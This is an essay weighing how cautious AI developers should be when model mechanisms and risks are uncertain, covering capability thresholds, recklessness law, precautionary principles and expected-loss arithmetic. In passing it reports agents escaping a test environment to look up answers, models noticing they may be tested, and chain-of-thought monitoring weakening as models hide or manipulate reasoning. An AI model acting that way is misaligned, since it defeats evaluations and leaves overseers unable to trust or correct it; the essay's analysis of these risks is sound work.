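# How cautious to be about AI when its closeness to human cognition is uncertain

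## The question and the terms it needs

A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) decides every few months whether to go ahead with a model more capable than its last. Nobody, including the company's own engineers, can fully explain how such a model works or say with confidence how close it is to doing what human minds do. Nobody knows in advance whether the next model will be able to do something dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or doing most of the research that leads to its own successors. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how cautious to be, partly because they expect different things of the technology and partly because they differ on how to act when their expectations are uncertain.

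Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced the decision in 2026 over Claude Mythos 5.1. Like its competitor OpenAI, it has set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it has promised stronger safeguards. In the model's safety document, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It held this judgment "with some uncertainty" and released the more restricted public version with biological safeguards it was already using.

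Such judgments are open to dispute. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the following version also fell short of the higher biological threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what test score would have crossed it. He rejected Anthropic's finding that the model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research, because METR, an outside evaluator, had just estimated that AI was accelerating such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. OpenAI, by contrast, found that its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to a passage of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). It still released the model, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

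### How developers build what they do not understand

*Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) reports that every leading developer now has a team whose job is to work out what its own AI is doing. It is not obvious why a company would need such a team for a product it made.

Programmers write ordinary software instruction by instruction. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the example of a food-delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because somebody wrote that feature. Nobody writes the abilities of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in this way. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Developers choose the network's layout, the data and the procedure that adjusts the weights, but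 not the weights themselves, which number in the billions or even trillions in a large model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes training in stages. In the first, pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and guesses the next word. An algorithm compares the guess with the actual next word and shifts the weights very slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the next stage, post-training, the developers reward outputs they want and penalise those they do not. People judge some of these outputs, and in mathematics and computer code an automatic check can often judge them instead.

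Training a neural network requires only a measure of how wrong its output was. No one needs a theory of how to answer a question, or of what the network does when it answers one, so developers can train a network successfully and still not understand how it works. They can print out every weight and follow every multiplication, which is more than any neuroscientist can do with a brain. But the network spreads what it has learned across many units, so they can seldom point to the part responsible for a given behaviour.

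Amodei repeats his colleague Chris Olah's saying that AI systems "are grown more than they are built". In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg similarly compares making them to raising a tomato plant. The gardener waters and weeds but still cannot say how the plant works. The comparison can mislead if taken too far. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Sean Trott points out that researchers do know some things about how language models work, and that the metaphor conveys why gaps remain.

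Training can produce abilities nobody asked for, which is a problem for a company deciding on its next model. Bengio and colleagues call these emergent capabilities, and define them as hard to predict even with full information about the training set-up. Developers also can't rely on the training objective to predict what a model will learn, because a network that learns to predict the next word learns whatever helps with prediction, and this overlaps only partly with being truthful or useful. So developers find out what they have made by testing it, but the tests also have problems, which are discussed in "Tests of how near AI is to human cognition". For example, Anthropic's 5.2 models voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behavior in real use harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives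 with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

### Closeness, mechanism and severity

Discussions of AI risk often treat three separate claims as if each followed from the one before: that nobody understands these systems, that they may be nearly as able as we are, and that they may destroy us. A hydrogen bomb has no cognition and its designers understand it well, yet it can kill millions. The neural networks that beat every human at chess are about as opaque as language models, but they endanger nobody.

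The first two terms concern ability. *Practical equivalence* is the state in which a system does the mental work that matters as well as a person does, even if its internal processes have nothing in common with a brain's. *Closeness* is how far present systems are from that state. The literature contains several similar definitions, most of them under the name of artificial general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists definitions that range from doing most economically valuable work at human level, through matching a well-educated adult across the core areas of cognition, to equalling the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Two people who agree about the technology can differ by decades about when it will arrive if they use different definitions.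 Anthropic's statement in July 2026 that its model Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its own research scientists and engineers was about closeness for one kind of work in one firm.

An AI system's closeness to human cognition is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Sarma and colleagues note that systems well short of general intelligence might still pose significant risks in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion. A model could be very bad at most office work and still provide dangerous information about viruses.

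*Mechanistic understanding* means knowing which internal processes produce a system's behaviour, well enough to predict what it will do in new situations. Interpretability is the research that tries to gain this understanding. Lacking it harms nobody directly, as the chess programs show, but it limits what anyone can rule out. Amodei argues that developers who cannot see a model's mechanisms cannot meaningfully predict harmful actions they never intended, and so struggle to rule them out. He also concedes that the same opacity makes it hard to find definitive evidence that the dangers are real. Ignorance of the mechanism is therefore, on its own, a reason to take a wider range of outcomes seriously, including harmless ones.

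*Catastrophe* here means irreversible harm to very many people, up to human extinction. A chatbot that invents a legal precedent has failed, but the failure is not a catastrophe because a court can correct it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is a game-theoretic paper on whether self-interest could lead countries to halt work on superintelligence. It reports that median expert forecasts of extinction often lie around 5%, and it uses 15% for a wider sense of catastrophe that includes the permanent loss of human control. The paper warns that the studies behind these figures face significant uncertainty. The figures also cover the whole transition to AI far beyond human ability, not the risk from a single model.

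The risk that an AI system's dangerous ability leads to catastrophe depends a good deal on *alignment*, which means making the system's aims and conduct match what people intend. A very capable, well-aligned system may do no harm of its own accord, but people with bad intentions could still misuse it. Alignment with its makers' wishes would therefore not be enough unless they could also keep such people from using it or make it refuse to help them.

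### The two arguments

One argument for caution is that it is reckless to build a more capable system while its makers can neither explain it nor rule out catastrophe. The harm might be permanent, whereas the benefits would still be worth having if they came later.

The opposing argument is that uncertainty about when or whether AI will become dangerous is no reason to stop developing it. The danger may be decades away, while delay does harm at once by postponing medical treatments and imposing rules written before anyone knew what they should forbid.

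Bengio and colleagues describe the same tension as an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Both sides already accept that the facts are uncertain, so pointing this out again will not change either side's position. They disagree about *calibration*, which usually means matching confidence to how often one turns out right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. By extension, caution is well calibrated when it matches the size and likelihood of the danger. A weather forecaster can check her predictions against thousands of past days, but human-level AI, as Sarma and colleagues observe, is a one-time event that has not yet occurred, so nobody has a record of predicting it correctly.

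### When waiting pays

Some simple arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose a developer can go ahead now or wait for a fixed period, say a year, and use the time to make the system safer. Let p be the chance that the next system is dangerous, in the sense of having abilities that could lead to catastrophe, and let h be the chance that catastrophe follows if it is. The chance of catastrophe from going ahead is then p × h. Waiting removes a share r of that risk. Write L for the loss that a catastrophe would bring and C for the cost of waiting, in the same units. The expected loss that waiting prevents is the product of the first four terms, and waiting pays when

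p × h × r × L > C

This is the break-even condition. Because L is so hard to measure, it is easier to set a limit on C as a share of L. If p is 10%, h is 5% and r is 50%, their product is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.0025, so waiting is worthwhile if C is less than 0.25% of L. If L counts only the lives of the roughly eight billion people now on Earth, the limit is 20 million lives. Some 60 million people die each year, so a year's wait would fail the test only if it held back advances that would have saved at least a third of them. Counting future generations in L would make the limit much higher.

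If the danger is much more likely, with p at 50% and the rest unchanged, the limit rises fivefold, to 1.25%. The two limits show roughly when it matters to know how close AI is. If what we lose by waiting is less than 0.25% of the potential loss, waiting is worthwhile on either estimate of p. If it is more than 1.25%, waiting isn't worthwhile on either. Only someone who puts it between those two figures needs to settle whether p is nearer 10% or 50% before deciding. Much of the argument about timelines, meaning estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, proceeds as if everyone were in that range.

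The term r deserves more attention than it gets. If r is zero, the product is zero, and waiting is worth nothing however close the danger is. If nobody learns how to make the system safer during a year of waiting, the developer faces the same risk at the end of it. The argument that building is reckless is therefore incomplete without a reason to expect that waiting would lead to a safer system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works through a twelve-month pause in which safety research achieves nothing. "Mathematical models of when to wait" discusses that model and others that add time, learning and rivals.

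These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured p, h or r for any real model, but they are not very far from what others assume. If thirty successive models shared the 15% risk from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* equally, each would carry about 0.5%, which is also the product of 10% and 5%. An equal split is implausible because later models will presumably be more capable, and the risk from any particular model could be far from the average.

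Even if nobody can defend a number for p for a technology without precedent, as some people will object, a developer must still either release the model or hold it back. Either choice makes sense only on some view of how the two sides of the condition compare. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, counts among the hardest cases those in which an activity has large benefits and a catastrophic outcome whose probability is difficult or impossible to specify. One response is the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting before there is proof of harm, which "The argument that building what we do not understand is reckless" examines.

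Tests and forecasts are evidence about p, but only as far as general ability is a guide to dangerous ability. Laboratory studies of what goes on inside models are evidence about h. They also inform r, because they give some idea of how much a year's research would achieve. The history of earlier sciences informs r and C, since some of them did stop and wait. The way AI companies have acted when they could not rule out danger also informs both terms.

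## The argument that building what we do not understand is reckless

Written out in full, the argument that AI developers are reckless has four premises:

1. Developers can test a model in only some of the situations in which people will use it.
2. Without mechanistic understanding, developers have nothing that warrants extending the test results to new situations.
3. Some failures in those new situations would be irreversible.
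4. Anyone whose work might do irreversible harm to very many people must show that it is safe before going on.

If all four are true, developers who cannot show that their next model is safe should not build it.

Premise 1 is uncontroversial and applies to kettles as much as to AI. Premise 2 is too strong as worded. A crane operator who knows nothing about metallurgy still has good reason to trust a chain that has lifted a thousand similar loads. A more defensible version is that test results are weaker evidence the more a new situation differs from the tests, and that without an account of the mechanism it is hard to tell how much difference makes them unreliable.

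The weaker version is still a serious problem for AI. In the Hugging Face incident, which Yascha Mounk describes in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, AI agents broke out of a closed test environment and searched the internet for solutions to the test problems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the agents kept to one limit, not manipulating people, but went against the spirit of other values they had learned. Their keeping to that limit therefore did not show that they would follow the other values.

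Premise 3 requires only that irreversible failures are possible, however unlikely. Premise 4 is a moral rule, which research on neural networks could not establish.

### The legal meaning of recklessness

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, defines recklessness precisely. A person who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" acts recklessly if disregarding it is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same position. Someone who should have noticed such a risk but did not is negligent. This definition is useful outside a courtroom because it separates the parts of an accusation of recklessness.

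The leading developers are clearly conscious of the risk, since they publish long documents about it. They are also responsible for the decision to go ahead. In an account of its increasingly automated research, quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that people still decide "whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". It is less clear that the developers disregard the risk. A driver who sees ice and slows down has not disregarded it, and the companies would say that their safeguards do the same. Whether those safeguards are enough depends on how much risk remains.

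Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, denies that the risk is substantial. In his interview with Mounk, he puts extinction by AI in the same category as aliens landing tomorrow, and blames science fiction for the worry. But he accepts that biological warfare is a real existential risk. If Anthropic's judgment of Mythos 5.1 is right, AI can already add to that risk, even if no AI turns against the people who built it.

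The word "unjustifiable" matters most. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains that state's version of the definition, quotes an example from the Code's drafters. A surgeon performs an operation that he knows will very probably kill the patient, because he reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. Although the risk is very substantial, he is not reckless. A man who fires at a stranger for fun, using a gun with one bullet in a thousand chambers, takes a risk of only 0.1%, but few juries would excuse him.

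The surgeon's defence is that he had no safer alternative. An AI developer could wait, but waiting is safer only if r in the break-even condition is above zero. The surgeon also normally has the consent of his patient, who stands to gain from the operation, whereas a developer imposes its risk on eight billion people, most of whom have had no say.

The legal definition of recklessness does not mention ignorance of how something works. Such ignorance matters only because it makes the risk harder to put an upper limit on. A developer that fully understood its model and knew it had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe would be more reckless than one that did not understand its model but had good evidence that the chance was below 0.01%.

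Premise 4 does not follow from the legal meaning either. In a criminal court the prosecutor must prove recklessness, while premise 4 requires the builder to prove safety, as a drug company must before it can sell a medicine. The Code's drafters also admitted that there is "no way to state this value judgment that does not beg the question", and they left the judgment to the jury. People who call AI development reckless have already made that judgment and still need to give reasons for it.

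### A developer's version of the argument

Pachocki helps decide how fast a leading AI company moves, and in an essay that OpenAI published on 6 September 2026, he accepts more of the argument than one might expect.

Pachocki, like Olah, describes AI as grown. Researchers study the result much as neuroscientists study a brain, and find small mechanisms but no description of the whole that they can fully understand. He calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments. Their results sometimes surprise the people who run them, and become harder to interpret as the models improve. The researcher Nick Cammarata doesn't think the opacity is permanent. He argues that it is largely due to bad tools, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. His argument bears on the evidence in "Laboratory studies of how well AI models are understood".

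Like Sarma and colleagues, Pachocki argues that AI can become dangerous before it reaches human level, because it need only surpass enough human abilities, not match all of them. Current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others, so a model's strengths need not resemble a person's. If he is right, a developer who delays precautions until AI is practically equivalent to humans could easily act too late, however the dispute over human-level intelligence in "Tests of how near AI is to human cognition" is resolved.

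The technical part of the essay is about generalization, which is how a model applies what it learned in training to unfamiliar situations. Developers use two main methods to make good conduct carry over. One is to reward the model for actions that fit a written set of principles. Pachocki says this can work very well in the average case but relies heavily on which situations the training covered. The other is to build on the text from which the model first learned, for example by adding material chosen to encourage good behavior. Later training on very hard tasks can undo this, because the model may learn to bend good-sounding reasoning towards whatever achieves the goal. He says that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalization and seems unlikely to develop one soon without the help of more powerful AI.

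OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring because it lacks a theory. Its models write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The company tries to reward only the outcome, not the steps, so that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide a bad aim from monitors by keeping it out of its written reasoning. Pachocki reports that this monitoring is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, many of which OpenAI has to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

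Pachocki thus in effect agrees with premises 1 and 2, at least in their weaker form, but he doesn't accept that developers must therefore stop. He thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, criminals could train agents to do harm, and AI may help someone to engineer a pathogen. Defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

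The argument from defence increases C, the loss from waiting, in the break-even condition. It is convincing where attackers already have capable models, because a pause in training would not take those models away. It is weaker as a reason to train stronger models, since each new one may also give attackers new capabilities once someone steals or copies it. Defence also requires models that are aligned as well as powerful, and Pachocki says that no company has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed responsibly for much longer. A developer could instead give its best existing models to the people who protect hospitals and power grids while it holds back the next one.

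Pachocki gives another argument for continuing, which may matter more. He says progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been tied to progress in AI as a whole. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for instance, became possible only once models reasoned in words. If this continues to hold, researchers who stop making more capable models will also learn less about safety, and r will be smaller than advocates of a pause expect, though not zero, because there is plenty left to learn about existing models.

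*Capo scienziato di OpenAI avverte*, published by the Italian news site Key4biz, objects that OpenAI warns of a race it helps to lead, and that the company proposes to control AI mainly by building more advanced AI. OpenAI does have an interest in proposing this. It has no such interest in admitting that its main monitoring method is becoming less reliable, so that part of the essay deserves more trust than the part about defences.

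Pachocki wants "widely mandated safety bars" for continued development, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Until those exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. OpenAI itself slowed down in August 2026. He thinks developers should scale no faster than their confidence in safety allows. This rule is less strict than premise 4, but it still leaves open how much confidence is enough.

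### Weak and strong precaution

Those who want the builder to prove safety usually appeal to the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong version. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* covers the best-known wording of each. Governments adopted the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote the strong version in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They held that the proponent of an activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof.

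Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, distinguishes the weak version from the strong one. The weak version holds that a lack of certainty is not a reason against precautions, while the strong version holds that it is a reason for them, so that if we cannot rule out serious harm, we must take serious measures to prevent it.

Most people on both sides of the AI debate could accept the weak version. It rebuts the claim that regulators must wait for proof, but the term "cost-effective" still requires comparing costs and benefits, so the weak version cannot support premise 4. That premise needs the strong version, which Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy applied to AI in an essay for the magazine Nautilus. They argue that controlling a superintelligent system would require people to explain and predict its choices and to check those explanations and predictions, and that none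 of this is possible for a black box far cleverer than they are. With so much at stake, they say, merely probabilistic confidence is unacceptable, and companies must show that their products are safe.

No engineer could meet that standard. Hunt and Yampolskiy themselves say that we have only probabilistic confidence in mathematicians' proofs. They also believe that controlling a self-improving AI is impossible even in principle. If so, a pause would not make such a system safer, and they are arguing for never building one. That position is coherent, but it depends on their claim of impossibility, which present ignorance is not enough to establish.

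Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong precaution, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A regulator who keeps a new medicine off the market until its maker proves it safe protects people from side effects, but leaves others to die of the disease. Refusing and approving the medicine both risk serious harm, so someone who applied the strong principle consistently could not do either, or even do nothing. Sunstein argues that people find the principle helpful only because they notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

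One reply is to apply strong precaution only to catastrophic risks, which Sunstein himself accepts need special treatment. Patients may die while a medicine is delayed, but regulators can still approve it later, whereas nobody could correct a mistake that led to extinction. This reply works if delaying AI would at worst postpone its benefits, but not if delay could itself lead to catastrophe, perhaps because a less careful developer gets ahead or because nobody has a defence against an engineered pathogen. Then both choices risk catastrophe, and we have to ask which catastrophe is more likely, a question that those who appeal to the strong principle had hoped to avoid.

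### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner offered a more moderate basis for premise 4 in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should require much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

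A little algebra makes the point exact. Let q be the probability that a system is dangerous, A the loss from treating a dangerous system as safe, and B the loss from holding back a safe one. Treating it as safe has the smaller expected loss when q × A is less than (1 − q) × B, which is the same as

q < B / (A + B)

If A is nine times B, a developer can go ahead when the chance of danger is below 10%. If A is 999 times B, the chance has to be below 0.1%. So no single standard of proof suits both a model that might give poor legal advice and one that might help start an epidemic. "Show that it is safe" then means that developers must provide more evidence when the possible harm is greater, and they might be able to meet that demand.

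Testing alone cannot meet the more extreme versions of the demand. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if a system does not fail once in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show by tests alone that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million trials without one, all similar to real use. Premise 2 matters most here, because a good account of the mechanism could replace trials that nobody can run. Without such an account, a developer has no obvious way to justify such a low figure.

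In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Rudner had already argued that settling on a probability is itself a decision that the evidence is good enough. Whoever is right about science in general, AI companies don't divide the work as Jeffrey recommended. The same company often designs the test, judges the result, decides what counts as dangerous and profits from the release. Rudner's argument therefore supports having outsiders set the standard of evidence, because they would bear most of the loss from a mistake.

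### Planning for the worst case

Some people think the probabilities in such formulas are worthless for a technology without precedent. They can instead use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes, without probabilities.

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is absurd as a general rule for living. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker who could leave a tedious job for an excellent one in Chicago, but would have to fly there. Since the plane might crash, a follower of maximin would stay in New York. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to certain conditions, most of which he takes from John Rawls's theory of justice. The people deciding must have no reliable information about how likely the outcomes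 are. They must care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The other options must have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, so that nobody can invoke the rule just by imagining a disaster.

The legal scholar Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that AI is a prime case for maximin. He is replying to the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil, who held that estimates of extinction risk are too unfounded to guide policy. Governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification on rough estimates, he points out, and most AI experts in a recent survey put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. (The majority was narrow at best: in a survey of about 2,800 AI researchers that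 came out that January, between 38% and 51% gave such an answer, depending on the wording.)

Tokson also thinks these estimates have some basis, because forecasters can break the risk into parts and look for a precedent for each. Machines already beat people at some tasks, existing AI systems sometimes pursue the wrong goal, and people have driven many less capable species to extinction. Forecasters can then multiply the probabilities of the parts to estimate the whole risk.

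The two halves of Tokson's case are in some tension, because the better the estimates are, the less reason there is to use a rule that ignores them. He also allows that regulation would be unjustified if the benefits it impeded probably outweighed the harms, which a strict follower of maximin could not concede. The bill he supported, California's SB 1047, was mild. It would have set basic safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models, and the governor vetoed it later the same month. If extinction is the worst case, it remains possible under basic safety requirements, so strict maximin would favour a ban. Tokson's position is closer to giving bad outcomes extra weight.

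Gardiner's other conditions are also hard to meet. Nobody could accept extinction, but people with a fatal disease care a great deal about what AI might add to medicine. Nearly everyone could wait a year for those gains, but far fewer could accept giving them up for good, so the condition about gains supports a short pause much better than a permanent ban. Maximin also gives no answer if extinction is a realistic outcome of both options, because their worst cases are then equally bad.

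Requiring threats to be realistic excludes very little unless someone defines "realistic". David Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, observes that horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans, after about 300,000 years, already face existential risks of their own making. He concludes that even a well-aligned artificial general intelligence might be a liability, and that this uncertainty gives us a duty to be cautious. Klotz doesn't ask anyone to abandon AI research. But if such a general worry is enough to justify maximin, then maximin would forbid almost everything.

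Other philosophers doubt that any rule of this sort can work. H. Orri Stefánsson proves in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that two plausible versions of the principle are hard to reconcile with ever accepting a trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. In *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, Mariam Thalos denies that one rule or formula can capture what careful people do.

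Buchak's more workable alternative is to give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would, without ignoring the good ones. In her example, law school offers a 99% chance of a success worth 1, music school offers a 10% chance of a success worth 10, and failure at either is worth 0. The expected values are 0.99 for law and 1 for music, so someone who goes by averages will slightly prefer music. A more cautious person might weight success by the square of its probability and give failure the rest of the weight. Law then scores 0.98 and music 0.1.

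The same method applies to the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to wait a year. The chance of catastrophe was 0.5% if it went ahead and 0.25% if it waited, so judging by averages, waiting was worth up to 0.25% of the loss, or 20 million lives. Squaring the probability of escaping catastrophe raises the weight on catastrophe to almost 1% for going ahead and almost 0.5% for waiting. This doubles the most that waiting could be worth, to about 0.5% of the loss, or 40 million lives. Cubing the probability would roughly triple the original figure. These increases are large, but smaller than the fivefold increase from raising the chance that the system is dangerous from 10% to 50%. Even quite a strong aversion to risk does not justify unlimited precaution.

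Buchak also says that when we choose for other people and do not know how cautious they are, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She had future generations and the climate in mind, but AI developers are in much the same position. In her later paper *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), she argues that concern for bad outcomes is a better foundation for precaution than dislike of unknown odds. If she is right, the case for caution about AI rests more on how bad the worst outcomes are than on how little we understand the system.

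### One model or the whole series

Premise 4 is about someone's "work", and it makes a great difference whether this means one model or all of them. Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that precaution usually applies only above some threshold of probability or severity. Each slightly more advanced model adds very little to the total risk and may bring large benefits, so a regulator who assesses one release at a time will probably allow them all, while a regulator who assesses the whole series would probably recommend caution. The precautionary principle does not determine whether to assess each release or the whole series.

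Suppose the threshold is 1% and each of thirty models carries a 0.5% risk. None of them reaches the threshold, though together they carry a risk of about 14%. Adding up expected losses avoids this problem because it counts small risks as well as large ones. But a company deciding about its next release has no reason to include the risks from its competitors' models, so a limit on the total would have to come from a government or an agreement among the companies.

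Vredenburgh also draws on a distinction between harm from a single event and harm that accumulates. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks gradually ran down their reserves, and the system seemed to cope until it could no longer absorb a shock. If AI spreads through armies, markets and governments in a similar way, each model could do well when tested on its own while the combined system became more fragile. Central banks now run stress tests on the financial system, and she argues that we need ways to measure how vulnerable other social systems are to AI.

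### Medicines and human minds

Doctors regularly use treatments that nobody fully understands. Surgeons took up ether within months of an 1846 demonstration in Boston, and scientists still disagree about exactly how general anaesthetics make people unconscious. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over some 70 years although how it works is still partly unknown. It came into use through a long series of experiments, from herbal medicine and chemical purification to animal studies and clinical trials.

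These cases refute premise 2 in its original form. Trials can justify trust without an account of the mechanism, but only under certain conditions. Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug in a trial and none of them dies. By the rule of thumb above, the death rate is probably below one in a thousand, but many people could still die once millions take the drug. Regulators can accept this risk because each dose harms at most one patient, doctors will report the deaths, and regulators can then withdraw the drug. In 1848 a fifteen-year-old, Hannah Greener, died under chloroform while a doctor was removing her toenail. Her death was irreversible, but the harm did not spread to other patients, and later doctors could learn from it.

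Trial and error is a sensible way to improve much of what AI does, as it is with drugs, even if nobody knows how the model works. If a model gives bad tax advice, for example, the developer can correct it. The comparison with drugs does not hold for harm that spreads or that nobody can reverse. A vaccine that passed from person to person would be a closer parallel, because a small trial could not show its effect on a whole population and nobody could recall it afterwards. A drug also cannot act differently because it is in a trial, but an AI model might, since some models have produced text saying that they may be undergoing a test.

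People also trust one another without knowing how brains work. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Eric Schliesser, 2026) uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's term "epistemic opacity" for a process whose input and output are visible but whose steps nobody can follow in time for it to be useful. Some simulations that physicists rely on are opaque in this sense, and other people's minds, and even our own, often are too. If opacity alone made it reckless to rely on something, it would be reckless to fly with a human pilot.

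Passengers have other grounds for trusting pilots, including long experience of how people behave and some knowledge of themselves. Pachocki argues that these grounds do not carry over to AI because machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process, so we cannot assume that it follows human principles or applies them to new situations as people would. The writer Robert Wright disagrees about the difference, saying in Mounk's *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us* that these systems are a lot like the human mind and perform its core functions.

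Even if Wright is correct, AI's likeness to human minds would justify trusting it only about as much as we trust people, and we do not trust any one person with the power to do unlimited harm. Two American officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot who was alone in the cockpit deliberately crashed his plane in the Alps, killing everyone on board, and many airlines then required two people in the cockpit. The crash gave passengers on other flights little reason to fear that their own pilots would do the same. They would have more reason to worry if AI flew the planes, because a developer may run many copies of one model with identical weights, so every copy would share the same flaw.

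## The argument that uncertain timelines justify carrying on

People who want AI development to continue often argue that nobody knows when AI will match people or what will happen when it does, and that this uncertainty is a poor reason to give up the benefits. They seldom claim to know that development is safe. The weakest form of the argument mistakenly treats an unknown danger as no danger. Two well-known bloggers argued over several stronger forms in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4.

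### Cowen and Alexander

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, opened the exchange with *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that most Americans alive today have known only physical safety and slow technological change, and that AI is about to end the slow change. He argues that nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw what printing would bring, including modern science and Hitler's writings, yet anyone replaying history would keep the press. Cowen thinks nobody can foresee the effects of AI any better. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He distrusts long arguments for doom because destruction is much easier to describe than the many ways a society might hold together.

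Cowen argues for going ahead with AI despite the uncertainty about whether it will turn out well, because the period of stability is ending anyway. He thinks a country that holds back will have the upheaval without the benefits, and may end up with Chinese AI instead of American. He supports work on alignment and has funded some of it, but he concludes that "we should take the plunge".

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, things will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would be reassured by the fact that the outcome was impossible to predict.

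Alexander then looks for a better argument that Cowen might have had in mind. One is that major inventions have never wiped out humanity, so the base rate is about zero. But one could equally count the times a human ancestor gave rise to a more intelligent species, about a dozen by his estimate, and say that the new species replaced its predecessor every time. Another is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, and so has a 1% chance. That works only if the outcomes are equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by thinking of more outcomes. Cowen also can't assume that an unproven danger has zero probability, as some doctors did in early 2020 when considering whether the new coronavirus could spread between people.

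Alexander's own rule is less convincing. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But a person who knew nothing about some object would then have to give 50% each to its being red, blue and green, which adds up to 150%. He doesn't use this rule for his 33% estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, which he presents as a judgment he reached after a lot of thought.

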